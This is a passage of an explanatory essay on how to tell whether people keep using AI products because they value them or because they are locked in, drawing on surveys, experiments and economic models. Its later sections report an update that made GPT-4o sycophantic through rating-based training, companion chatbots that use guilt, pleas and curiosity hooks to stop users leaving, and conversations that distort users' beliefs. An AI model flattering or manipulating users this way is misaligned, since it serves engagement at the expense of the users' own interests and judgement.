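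Battacharya, Hewett and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Predictive Value of Excess and Deficit Customer Patronization Intentions*, tried to find such customers with two survey questions, one about satisfaction and one about the intention to stay. They predicted each customer's intention to stay from their satisfaction, then looked for people whose answers differed from the prediction. Suppose customers who rate their satisfaction with a bank at 4 out of 10 typically rate their intention to stay at 5. A customer who rates satisfaction at 4 and intention to stay at 9 has an excess of 4 points, which satisfaction does not explain.

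To check what the excess means, the researchers surveyed 314 gym members. If the excess reflects switching costs, it should be largest among members on yearly contracts with cancellation charges and smallest among those free to leave each month. It varied by contract type in this way, so the measure seems to pick up at least some real barriers to leaving.

In one of their two main studies, they applied the measure to nearly 60,000 customer records from one bank. They called people with a large excess "stayers" and divided them by satisfaction into "elective stayers" and "prisoners". Over the following months, the bank's profit from elective stayers grew, while profit from prisoners showed no statistically significant growth. Measured by retention alone, both groups would have looked equally loyal.

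The prisoners' estimated growth was about 40% of the elective stayers', so the result doesn't show that they brought the bank no growth. The label "prisoners" is also rather strong, because Battacharya and colleagues split the group at the median, and a customer just below it may be fairly happy. Others may have low satisfaction and high intentions because they dislike every bank equally.

In a separate panel covering 21 banks, customers changed their main bank in 96 of 1,279 cases. Customers whose intention to stay was lower than their satisfaction implied were more likely to switch, but an intention higher than satisfaction implied did not predict who would stay. The two questions may therefore be better for finding customers who are free to leave than for finding those who are stuck.

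The question about staying would need rewording for an AI product used at work, because employees' intention to stay is weak evidence of attachment when their company has signed a three-year contract.

### Using several assistants at once

Consumer AI assistants seem easy to leave. In late 2025, Awan, Munaf and Noor surveyed people about seven AI chat assistants for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). Of 170 active users with complete answers, 82% had used at least two in the past six months and 53% at least three. They concluded that people treat assistants as interchangeable and that switching takes negligible effort, since users can simply open another browser tab.

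But they did not measure that cost. They recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks. More than a quarter of respondents with full demographic data were software developers, and about 80% used AI daily. These people probably find a new assistant easier to learn than most users do. Someone who tried a second assistant once in six months would also count as using two.

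Using several assistants removes some switching costs, in Farrell and Klemperer's sense, because these users have already learned to use each product. But they may keep years of project notes in one assistant and use the others for quick questions. They could then easily drop any of the others and still find the main one hard to leave. To measure this, a researcher would need to know which assistant holds the work that would be hard to move.

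People who use a second assistant are not necessarily content with the first. Awan and colleagues found that, among 45 Claude users, those who used more assistants tended to be less satisfied with Claude (a correlation of −0.39). They suggest that some were still looking for something better. They found no significant link among users of ChatGPT or Gemini.

Of the 21 people in the sample who had switched their main assistant to Gemini, 18 came from ChatGPT, as did 11 of the 14 who had switched to Claude. Of 69 paying ChatGPT users, 30 said they would keep their plan if the price rose by 25%, 15 said they would downgrade, 14 would go to a competitor and 10 would stop using AI tools. These answers are predictions rather than actions, but they suggest that more than half of the subscribers felt able to change something. The 30 who would keep their plan could be either delighted with ChatGPT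 or stuck with it.

People whose first AI assistant was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it at 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.82 for the 39 people who had used another assistant first. Awan and colleagues think that people judge other assistants by the standard their first one sets. Selective dropout could also explain the gap, since people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have stopped using it, while those who came to it later had already shown that they were willing to shop around. If the first explanation is right, satisfaction scores partly reflect inertia, as retention figures do.

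### Memory, bundles and mass cancellations

An assistant that remembers a user's family, job and unfinished projects can give better answers than one that starts from nothing. Long-term memory was the second most requested feature in Awan and colleagues' survey, after image and video generation, so people do not see it mainly as a way to lock them in. But they would lose more by leaving with every month of context the assistant stores.

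Moving a chat history to a new assistant only partly solves the problem of lost memory. A user might export hundreds of conversations and find that the new assistant cannot easily tell which still matter. A short summary of the user's preferences might transfer better, although it would lose detail. How much memory discourages switching depends on how long the new assistant takes to become as useful as the old one. If that takes three months rather than an afternoon, a user might sensibly stay with a product they would not choose today.

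People who use a bundled assistant may never have chosen it. When an employer buys office software with an assistant built in, staff find a button for it in their email and documents. A rival may write better, but using it means another purchase, another security review and a lot of copying and pasting. Farrell and Klemperer call the trouble of buying related products from different suppliers "shopping costs", and point out that firms can also create such costs by discounting bundles. High use of a bundled assistant might reflect its quality, the convenience of having it built in, or a finance department's refusal to pay for two tools. The employer could learn more by offering a random group of staff the rival inside the same software, at no extra charge.

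Many ChatGPT users cancelled in early 2026. A wave of cancellations like this provides more evidence about the people who leave than about those who stay. If 10 of every 100 subscribers cancel in a week, the company learns that at least 10 were free to leave. The remaining 90 may include people who approve of the product, people who considered leaving but decided it would be too much work, and people whose employer pays for the account.

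People's reasons for leaving matter too. Someone who leaves in protest at a company's conduct may have thought its assistant was excellent. Someone else may be mildly dissatisfied for a year but leave only when friends leave and recommend an alternative. That departure reveals that the person had stayed out of inertia, which the earlier retention figures didn't show. People who cancel a subscription can also keep using a free version. An analyst would want to know how much these people used the product before and after cancelling, whether they already had another assistant, and how many had come back six months later.

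None of this evidence concerns leaving AI altogether. A consultant who moves freely between four assistants could still be unable to do the job without one. For that kind of dependence, the relevant alternative is working unaided, which is more appealing the better the consultant can still do the job alone.

### Skill loss as a cost of leaving

Most switching costs are known when a person signs up, or at least stay about the same size. But if using AI weakens people's own skills, doing without it becomes harder the more they use it.

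Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested what happens just after people lose access to AI. In their first experiment, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, some with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers and others with no help. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to do alone. People who had used AI solved 57% of them, against 73% in the other group, and skipped 20%, against 11%. Participants' pay did not depend on how many problems they solved, and the researchers treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

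The researchers' exclusion rule may have exaggerated these differences. They dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but somebody who could not do fractions could still meet that threshold by copying from the AI. A second experiment instead screened participants with a test beforehand. The gap in problems solved shrank to 6 points (71% against 77%) but remained statistically significant, while the gap in skipping (10% against 7%) was no longer significant.

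How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% said they mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about the task.

Ten minutes is too short for anybody to forget fractions, so a more likely explanation is that the unaided group had just practised 11 or 12 problems, with corrections, while the AI group had practised fewer. Liu and colleagues also suggest that people come to expect immediate answers and then find it harder to persist. Either effect would make the first hours without AI unpleasant. But the experiments do not show that months of use cause a lasting loss of skill, or how quickly people would recover with practice.

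*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) models mathematically what could follow if the loss does last. Each person either works alone or uses AI. Working alone yields a benefit equal to the person's skill, *s*, which rises towards 1 with practice and falls towards a minimum while the person uses AI. Using AI yields *a* − *cx*, where *a* is the basic benefit, *x* is the share of people using AI, and *c* is how much value is lost when everyone's work looks alike. People tend to copy those who are doing better.

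This example uses the paper's values of 0.6 for *a*, 0.25 for *c* and 0 for the minimum skill. If nobody uses AI, everyone has a skill of 1 and earns 1. A person who tried AI would earn only 0.6, so almost nobody switches. If everyone has used AI for a long time, skills have fallen to 0 and AI users earn 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35. A person who stopped would at first earn nothing, so almost nobody switches back, although everyone earns about a third of what they would if nobody used AI.

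The population can therefore settle at either extreme, depending on where it starts. Past use also matters when the benefit of AI changes. With a small amount of random switching, AI use jumps to a high level only once *a* rises to about 0.925, and it does not drop back until *a* falls to about 0.325. Once use is high, AI could become much less useful within that range and nearly everyone would keep using it. A company that saw steady usage after a decline in quality might mistake this for loyalty.

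The result depends on how far skills can fall. If people always kept at least half of their skill, and nobody switched at random, both extremes would be stable only when *a* was between 0.75 and 1, rather than between 0.25 and 1 when skill can disappear completely. The narrower range seems more plausible for many jobs, since an experienced lawyer who has used AI for two years has not forgotten the law. Frigerio and colleagues cite research implying that unused cognitive skills lose half their strength over weeks to months, but nobody has yet fitted their theoretical model to data on real workers.

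The model also implies, unexpectedly, that improving AI systems can make their users more captive. If the systems produced more varied work, people would lose less by using the same tools as everyone else, so *c* would fall. Users would benefit, but they would also have one less reason to go back to working alone, which would make widespread use harder to reverse. Personalisation also improves a product while making its users more captive.

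Two workplaces with the same level of AI use and the same average skill can differ in how that skill is distributed. In one, everyone alternates between working with AI and working alone, and they all keep a moderate level of skill. In the other, half the staff never use AI and stay highly skilled, while the other half always use it and could hardly manage without it. Frigerio and colleagues find that when people stick to one way of working, the whole population is less likely to get locked in, but it can split into two groups like this. To tell the two workplaces apart, an employer would need to see how each person performs without AI, over a period long enough for them to get back into practice. A one-day test would mostly measure rustiness, as would the price people asked for giving up AI for a day.

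## Experiments that pay people to stop

Economists sometimes ask people what they would charge to go without AI for a month, which gives them more time than a single day to get back into practice at doing things themselves. The smallest payment a person would take to give something up for a stated time is their willingness to accept. Someone who would stop using chatbots for $20 but not for $19 has a willingness to accept of $20. This price shows how much a user would mind stopping, but they might mind because AI is helpful or because something bad would happen to them without it.

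### The price of a month without AI

People often struggle to name an exact price, so researchers can make each person one offer and ask for a yes or no. For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 1,908 American adults who used generative AI. In March 2026 they asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, for an amount chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500.

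One person's answer gives little information about how much they would need to be paid, since someone who refuses $20 might want $25 or $2,000. But when offers are random, the people offered $20 are similar on average to those offered $200. Researchers can therefore use the share who refuse each amount to plot a demand curve for AI, which shows how many users would keep it at each price.

The researchers modelled the probability of accepting *p* dollars as Λ(*α* + *β* ln *p*) and estimated *α* and *β* from the answers. Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. It equals one half when the expression in brackets is zero, so the median willingness to accept, the amount half of users would accept, is exp(−*α*/*β*) dollars. The mean is the area under the demand curve, which the researchers measured only up to $500.

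The median user would give up every chatbot for a month for about $11, but the mean price was $124.50. The mean is much higher because a minority of users put a very high price on access, and 12% refused even $500. If that 12% count as wanting exactly $500 each, they contribute $60 to the mean, or nearly half of it. The mean is therefore a poor guide to what the typical user would accept.

Both the mean and the median have risen since July 2025, when the mean was $98. That month's median is $3.39 in the paper's main table but $2.27 in its text, so the median has since grown about threefold or fivefold, depending on which figure is correct. A smaller survey in December 2024 found a median of 52 cents.

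The offers were hypothetical, so nobody received money or lost access, and people may have refused sums they would have accepted in cash. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect any such bias to affect both surveys, which would make the increase more reliable than the amounts.

Regular users' median was about $37 higher than infrequent users'. Using AI for work added about $9, even after the researchers accounted for how often people used it. The number of AI products a person used made no significant difference. Someone with several assistants can easily replace one, but this offer covered all of them.

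### Why captive users also ask for a high price

People who use AI at work may ask for more money to give it up because it helps them do their jobs, or because their jobs require it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not ask whether employers required the tools, so their results fit both explanations.

Suppose an accountant voluntarily uses an AI tool that saves her time she values at $180 a month. A claims handler gets $10 worth of help a month from his tool and would pay $30 a month to avoid the irritation of using it, but he would lose a $200 monthly bonus if he stopped. His willingness to accept, meaning the smallest payment for which he would give up the tool, is $10 − $30 + $200 = $180 a month, the same as hers.

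A researcher who asked the claims handler and the accountant for a price would conclude that they value AI equally. But if the insurer dropped its rule, the claims handler would stop without any payment, while the accountant would still want $180. To detect captive use, a researcher therefore needs each person's price with and without the constraint.

The prices that highly paid workers give are especially hard to interpret. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 (METR, 2026). The median respondent said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence of how much value the tools create. It had to estimate salaries from people's employers and locations, and some respondents would have given up more than their entire estimated pay.

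METR also points out that employers receive most of the value of extra work, so we might expect someone on a fixed salary to sacrifice very little for a tool that only makes them more productive. Some respondents may have been thinking about how much more pleasant AI makes their work, and others about what their manager would say if they fell behind for a month.

When people are asked how much money they would accept to give up AI, METR suggests removing their access for a month with some probability, so that their answers have consequences. It also recommends asking employers how much they would accept, and asking workers about other tools. A programmer might demand just as much to give up search engines, which would make a high price for AI less remarkable.

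### When everybody else uses the product

A product market trap is harder to measure than the effect of an employer's rule, because the constraint is other people's use. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, worked out how to do it. Benjamin Handel, who estimated the cost of inertia in health plans, is one of them. They compare a person's well-being in three situations. For the freelance designer who cannot afford to be the only one without AI, these might have the following values:

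- Nobody uses AI. This is the starting point, so its value is $0.
- Everyone uses AI, including the designer. She has to work faster for the same fees, which makes her $20 a month worse off than if nobody used it.
- Everyone except the designer uses AI. She loses clients and is $50 a month worse off.

If the designer stopped alone, she would go from −$20 to −$50, so she would want at least $30 to do it. If everyone stopped, she would go from −$20 to $0, so she would pay up to $20 for that. She is in a trap because she wants to keep using AI while others do, but would prefer that nobody used it.

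Let *u*(1, *X*) be a user's well-being when a share *X* of other people use a free product, and let *u*(0, *X*) be a non-user's well-being at the same share. The usual measure of the product's value to its user is *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*). The value of the product's existence is *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, 0). A trap occurs when the first is positive and the second is negative, which is possible only if other people's use makes non-users worse off.

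Researchers who estimate a product's value usually assume that it does not affect non-users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues multiplied their mean price by 115 million American users and 12 months, and concluded that generative AI gives users $172 billion a year in benefits beyond what they pay. The designer would add $30 a month to that total, although AI makes her $20 a month worse off. The survey cannot show how many users are in her position, because it only offered people the chance to stop alone.

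### Three questions about TikTok and Instagram

In the summer of 2023, Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students three questions about giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They told students that a computer would generate an offer for someone chosen at random. If the offer was higher than the amount that student had asked for, the student would receive the full offer for stopping. Otherwise the student would keep the app and get nothing. Exaggerating could not raise the payment, but a student who asked for $80 when $50 would have been enough might miss an offer of $60.

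The table shows the average answers from 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. A minus sign means students would pay for it to happen.

| What would you need if… | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| only you stopped? | $55 | $47 |
| you stopped, and researchers also offered to pay other students at your university to stop? | $39 | $37 |
| all participating students at your university stopped, including you? | −$24 | −$6 |

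The answers to the first question suggest that both apps are good for their users, since about 90% of them wanted a payment to stop. They asked for less when other students might also stop, because a social app is less useful with fewer people on it. 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to stop together, as were most students who did not use the apps.

Only the question about everyone stopping removes both the fear of being left out and the advantage of being one of the few who still have the app. If the question were about some others stopping, a student who turned down the payment would keep the app while many classmates gave it up, and might enjoy that exclusivity. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some students do value it.

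The valuations give stronger evidence of a trap for TikTok than for Instagram. Even if everyone stopped, the median Instagram user still valued keeping the app at $10, so the negative average came from a minority with strong objections. But when asked whether they would prefer to live in a world without the app, 57% of Instagram users said yes, compared with 33% of TikTok users. Four weeks without an app on one campus is a much smaller change than its permanent disappearance, so the exact share of users in a trap depends on which change a researcher asks about.

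Students might also have wanted everyone to stop because they dislike technology companies or seeing people on their phones. To check this, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked other students about map apps, which people can use whether or not their friends do. In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), they report that only 5% of respondents would prefer a world without these apps. Students valued maps less when everyone would lose them than when they would give them up alone, but the value remained positive. Some of the fall in value for social media may therefore come from a general dislike of technology, but the fall for Instagram was significantly larger than the fall for maps.

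The researchers asked users who preferred a world without their app why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the most common reason, given by 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users. A third of these TikTok users mentioned addiction, which might keep them on the app even if their friends left.

The researchers had said the mass deactivation would happen only if they recruited more than two-thirds of a university's students. They never reached that target, so no mass deactivation took place. Students asked about Instagram put the chance of reaching the target at 45% on average, so many probably took the question seriously. Students who thought the target more likely to be reached were no keener to keep the app.

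Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the apps more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram. The trap may be less common among students in general than in the experiment, but it probably is not limited to those who volunteered.

### Parents who would pay for AI and support a ban

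Bursztyn, Imas and other colleagues have since studied similar pressures in the use of AI for schoolwork. For *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), they recruited about 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and Britain. PNAS published the study in 2026 as *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*.

The researchers asked parents how much they would pay for their child to have a three-month premium AI subscription, which normally costs $60. Parents answered four times, supposing that 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. One in 100 participants would receive either the subscription or money, depending on their answer for the percentage closest to the real one. This gave parents a reason to answer honestly.

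Parents would pay an average of $1.83 more for every additional 10 percentage points of use by other teenagers. Going from 20% to 80% raised the amount by over 60%, or about $11, according to ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026). These figures imply that the average parent would pay less than $30 even at 80%, under half the normal price. Use by other teenagers increased demand considerably but did not make most parents desperate to buy.

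Before asking about prices, the researchers told all 993 parents in the main experiment that AI could improve students' writing while they used it. About half the parents also learned of a trial in which students who had used AI without restrictions scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning once they had to work without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills, but would pay about the same for the subscription.

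Their views on a ban did change. The researchers asked whether parents would prefer that no student could use AI tools, so that all students learned as they did before. Among parents who had heard only about the benefits, 44% said yes, compared with 57% of those who had also heard about the risk.

Competition would explain why parents' views changed but their demand did not. A parent may think that AI will weaken a child's skills over time, but also that the child will get worse marks than classmates if they go without it now. A ban would remove that disadvantage, but refusing to buy the subscription would not. Parents might also think that other people's children will copy answers while their own will use AI sensibly. They would then support a ban without wanting to give up their own subscription, even if they felt no pressure to keep up.

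A follow-up survey of 200 parents gives more direct evidence of pressure. A majority said that not using AI put their child at a disadvantage, and that they would not let their child use it if other children did not. In the main experiment, parents who supported a ban but let their child use AI were asked to explain why in their own words. Only about 20% mentioned falling behind, though this was the most common type of reason.

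Parents might also have taken other teenagers' use as a sign that the product was good. To test this, the researchers told one group of parents that 40% of teenagers in their state used AI and another group that 80% did, using figures from different samples in the researchers' surveys. The two groups rated AI's quality similarly and showed similar support for a ban. This makes social pressure the more likely explanation for the higher demand.

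Each parent in the main experiment saw all four levels of use together, so some may have guessed that the researchers expected higher prices at higher levels and answered accordingly. The researchers also excluded about half of the people who reached a question on the payment rules, because they got it wrong. The results therefore describe parents who could follow a fairly complicated procedure.

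The study gives good evidence that other people's use can increase demand for an AI product, but weaker evidence that AI users are in a trap. The parents were buying for their teenagers, who might have answered differently. Supporting a ban also cost the parents nothing, whereas the students had to say how much they would pay for everyone to give up TikTok. And some parents may object to AI that does homework but welcome an AI tutor that gives hints, which the question about a ban did not let them say.

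An experiment on AI at work could ask designers or programmers the same three questions that the students answered. It would need to specify who else would stop, because a programmer might be happy for everyone in her company to give up AI only if rival companies did so too.

### When stigma suppresses demand

Social pressure can also keep people from using a product they want, as it did when an evaluator could see Almog's freelancers following an AI's advice. Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, looked for this kind of hidden demand among 1,989 Americans. They described AI products with different features and prices and measured people's interest in each. Each product was for administrative help, studying, wellness, friendship or romance. People were most interested in practical uses and least interested in romance. Making a product free greatly increased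 interest, but the effect was weaker for products that offered a relationship, possibly because a lower price doesn't remove embarrassment.

Participants also expected other people to be more interested than they said they were themselves, and this gap was larger for the less popular purposes. Ash and colleagues conclude that stigma makes people understate their own interest. After they corrected for this, the estimated benefit to consumers of a free romantic companion became positive. They call this the "mirror image" of the social media trap.

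Suppose someone expects an AI companion to bring them $15 worth of enjoyment a month but $20 worth of embarrassment. They won't use it even if it is free, but they would start if the embarrassment disappeared.

Whether the correction is valid depends on why people think others are more interested than they are themselves. Some may be projecting a wish they don't want to admit to. Others may have read many news stories about people who fall in love with chatbots and overestimated how common this is. For this second group, the correction would show hidden demand where there is none. A person might also want an AI companion while believing it would be bad for them, so wanting one is not the same as endorsing its use on reflection.

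### Programmers who won't work without AI

Most of these prices come from hypothetical questions, but software developers have also responded to a researcher's real offer to pay them to work without AI.

In a 2025 METR trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to complete 246 tasks from their normal work on large open-source projects (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers had worked on these projects for five years on average. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could still choose not to use it.

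Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their task time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. The sample was small, at sixteen people, and the plausible range ran from 2% to 39% longer, but the difference between their estimate afterwards and the measured result was large.

The developers did not seem careless. Three-quarters said they read every line of code the AI wrote, and those for whom the researchers had data accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Reading, correcting and rejecting the AI's code took time, which may be hard to notice when the AI writes the code.

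After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, the AI code editor that most of them had used in it. Becker and colleagues think this shows that the developers were getting something valuable from it, perhaps because coding felt easier. Some developers said that coding with it took less effort, although another noticed no difference. The developers thought they were working faster, so they had not knowingly accepted slower work because it was less tiring, though that might have been a reasonable choice.

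The developers' continued use of Cursor is therefore good evidence that they liked it, but weaker evidence that they would endorse using it if they knew how it affected their speed. METR could have tested this by showing each developer their own times and checking a month later whether they still used Cursor. Those who did would have chosen it with a better idea of its effect on their speed.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and newer AI tools. In February, METR (2026) reported that a growing share of developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

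METR collected data on more than 800 tasks when it tried to repeat its study. It thinks that refusals affected only a minority of developers and tasks, but enough to make the results unreliable. Some press coverage overstated the problem. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* reported that METR "could not" repeat the study because developers refused to take part.

To see why refusals matter, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, cutting the total from 100 hours to 75. If the developer withholds the five tasks that AI speeds up, the researchers will find that it saves no time. The same problem affects any experiment that pays people to stop using AI, because those who would want the most money are the least likely to sign up.

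AI reduced the time needed by an estimated 18% among the ten developers who returned from the first trial and 4% among the new recruits. Neither result rules out a slowdown, but METR thinks that developers were probably working faster with AI by early 2026 and that the true gains were larger than its estimates. The developers who refused may therefore have judged the newer tools correctly, even though the first group had misjudged the older ones.

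### Endorsement or dependence

Turning down paid work to avoid working without AI is stronger evidence that people want to use it than a usage log is. These developers could choose their own tasks, and nobody in the study required them to use AI. Many employees with quotas lose money if they don't use AI, so their usage logs may not show that they want to.

However, METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and acknowledges that this probably contributed to the refusals. A developer who normally earns much more may not give up much by turning down $50 an hour. METR could separate the two causes by randomly offering some developers the old rate. If nearly all of them accepted, the lower pay would explain most of the refusals.

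Refusing to work without a tool also does not show that a person is captive to it. Many programmers would turn down a job that banned internet use, but few wish the internet did not exist. One developer in the study compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. The developer may feel this way because working without AI really is slower, or because their own skills have weakened.

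A developer's refusal to stop using AI could similarly reflect AI's advantages, a loss of skill, or both. Skill loss would make the first weeks without AI unusually hard, but the work should get easier with practice. Researchers could pay developers to stop for a month, then ask what they would want for a second month. If someone wanted $3,000 for the first month but only $500 for the second, most of the $3,000 was probably compensation for getting used to working without AI again.

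If the price stayed at $3,000, AI might be just as useful as the developer thought, or the developer might still worry about falling behind colleagues who use it. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers could pay whole teams to stop together and compare their prices with those of developers who stop alone.

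## Engagement and ratings in AI products

Paying people to stop using an AI product is slow and expensive, whereas AI companies already collect clicks, session lengths, return visits and thumbs-up ratings from all their users. These records seem to be better evidence of genuine trust for people who chat with an assistant at home than for employees with quotas, since home users choose to use it and can often switch to a free rival. But even people who are free to leave may misjudge the results they get, or disapprove of their own use on reflection.

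### Revealed and considered preferences

In economics, a person's revealed preferences are the tastes that would explain their choices. In *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), Beshears, Choi and colleagues contrasted these with normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. Researchers cannot observe interests directly, but they can try to find out what someone would choose after reflection and with the relevant facts (their considered preferences).

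Beshears and colleagues listed five circumstances in which people's choices are likely to differ from their interests. People may accept a default without actively choosing it, face a complicated decision, have little experience of the product, be the target of marketing, or weigh a benefit now against a harm later. Someone who asks a new chatbot for legal advice at midnight, without having changed any settings, could be in four of these situations.

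In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan modelled a user with an impulsive side, which often decides from moment to moment whether to continue using a platform, and a reflective side, which cares about the long run. A platform that looks only at engagement can end up serving the impulsive side.

Suppose a man opens a companion app for a 20-minute chat, which he values at 10p a minute. He then stays for another 40 minutes that he would pay 3p a minute to have back. He gains £2 and loses £1.20, so the app is worth 80p to him that evening. If a new feature keeps him there for 90 minutes instead of 60, he loses £2.10 on the 70 minutes he regrets and ends up 10p worse off than if he had never opened the app. The company sees a 50% rise in use. If he notices the problem, he may delete the app and lose the 20 minutes he enjoyed as well.

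The usual engagement measures can all rise without users approving of the product. A reply that ends with a teaser attracts another click. Sessions get longer when the first answer is wrong and the user has to ask again. People return out of habit, or because earlier advice didn't work. A thumbs-up at least requires a judgement, but people usually give it before they know how the advice turned out.

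### The update that test users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the company scores the model's responses using several "reward signals" and adjusts the model to produce more responses like those that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

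Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared it with the old one on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The users seemed to like it, and the automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific test for it. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

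The user test was a weak check partly because it relied on the same kind of feedback as the training. If training teaches a model to win thumbs-up ratings by agreeing with people, the model will tend to do well on a test that counts those ratings. In its first statement on the episode, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since said that it will block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when user tests look good.

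OpenAI did not publish the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much users preferred the update. It also did not report whether the same people later changed their minds. The episode shows that favourable ratings can accompany behaviour the developer considers harmful, but it gives less evidence about what users would have thought on reflection.

### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

Some users of companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or listeners, say goodbye before they leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users did so in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three sets of chat records. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations.

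The researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user on six companion apps, exchange four messages with a chatbot and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used guilt, curiosity or another emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on mental wellness and never used these tactics, so companion apps evidently don't need them to function.

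The researchers then asked 1,161 adults to chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and send it a farewell. Each received one of six replies and could leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. The table shows how much people did after the reply. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read one of these replies (the neutral goodbye was slightly different) and rated whether they would consider giving up an app that sent it.

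| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to give up the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| A hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| A complaint that the user has not answered | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
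| A plea that the chatbot needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The hint worked best, and statistical analysis linked its effect to curiosity. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, which fits with short, irritated replies. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. In a repeat of the experiment with 1,160 people, those who saw the hint were 15 to 18 points more curious than those who saw the neutral goodbye, but the two groups expected to enjoy continuing about equally.

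De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing after one of the five tactics. In 75.4% of these, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, including one who reassured the chatbot when it pleaded. An engagement dashboard would have counted all of these people as more engaged.

Participants in the experiment probably differed from real users in how much they wanted to leave. The researchers told them to send a farewell and wait for the reply, whereas a real user may be late for dinner. Even the most effective reply added less than a minute and a half on average, and wanting to hear one more thing does no obvious harm. The enjoyment questions asked whether continuing would be fun, not whether people were later glad they had stayed.

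People said the plea and the grabbed arm would make them consider leaving, so a company that tracked customers for several months might notice the damage these replies do. It would be less likely to notice a problem with the hint, because people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye but were no more inclined to give up the app.

### Ratings of disempowering conversations

Users sometimes ask for things they later regret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for "potentially disempowering" conversations, which could lead a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. In one common pattern, a user repeatedly asks what to write to a romantic interest and seems to send the AI's words unchanged.

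The researchers used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort a person's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 their value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 their actions. Mild cases of each kind occurred in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations.

Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But when there were signs that the AI had actually distorted a person's value judgements or actions, the share was well below average.

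This reversal comes partly from how distorted actions were defined. The signs that a conversation had distorted someone's actions often included regret, as when a user wrote "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent. People who say they regret following advice are unlikely to rate the conversation highly, so the result does not show that most people who send AI-written messages come to regret it. Users also choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer.

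The exception was users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs because of the AI. They still gave more favourable ratings than average, probably because they had not discovered the mistake. Similarly, the crew of the Royal Majesty would have rated their navigation system well until the ship ran aground. Asking users for a second rating later would help only if they had discovered the mistake by then.

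### Wanting without liking

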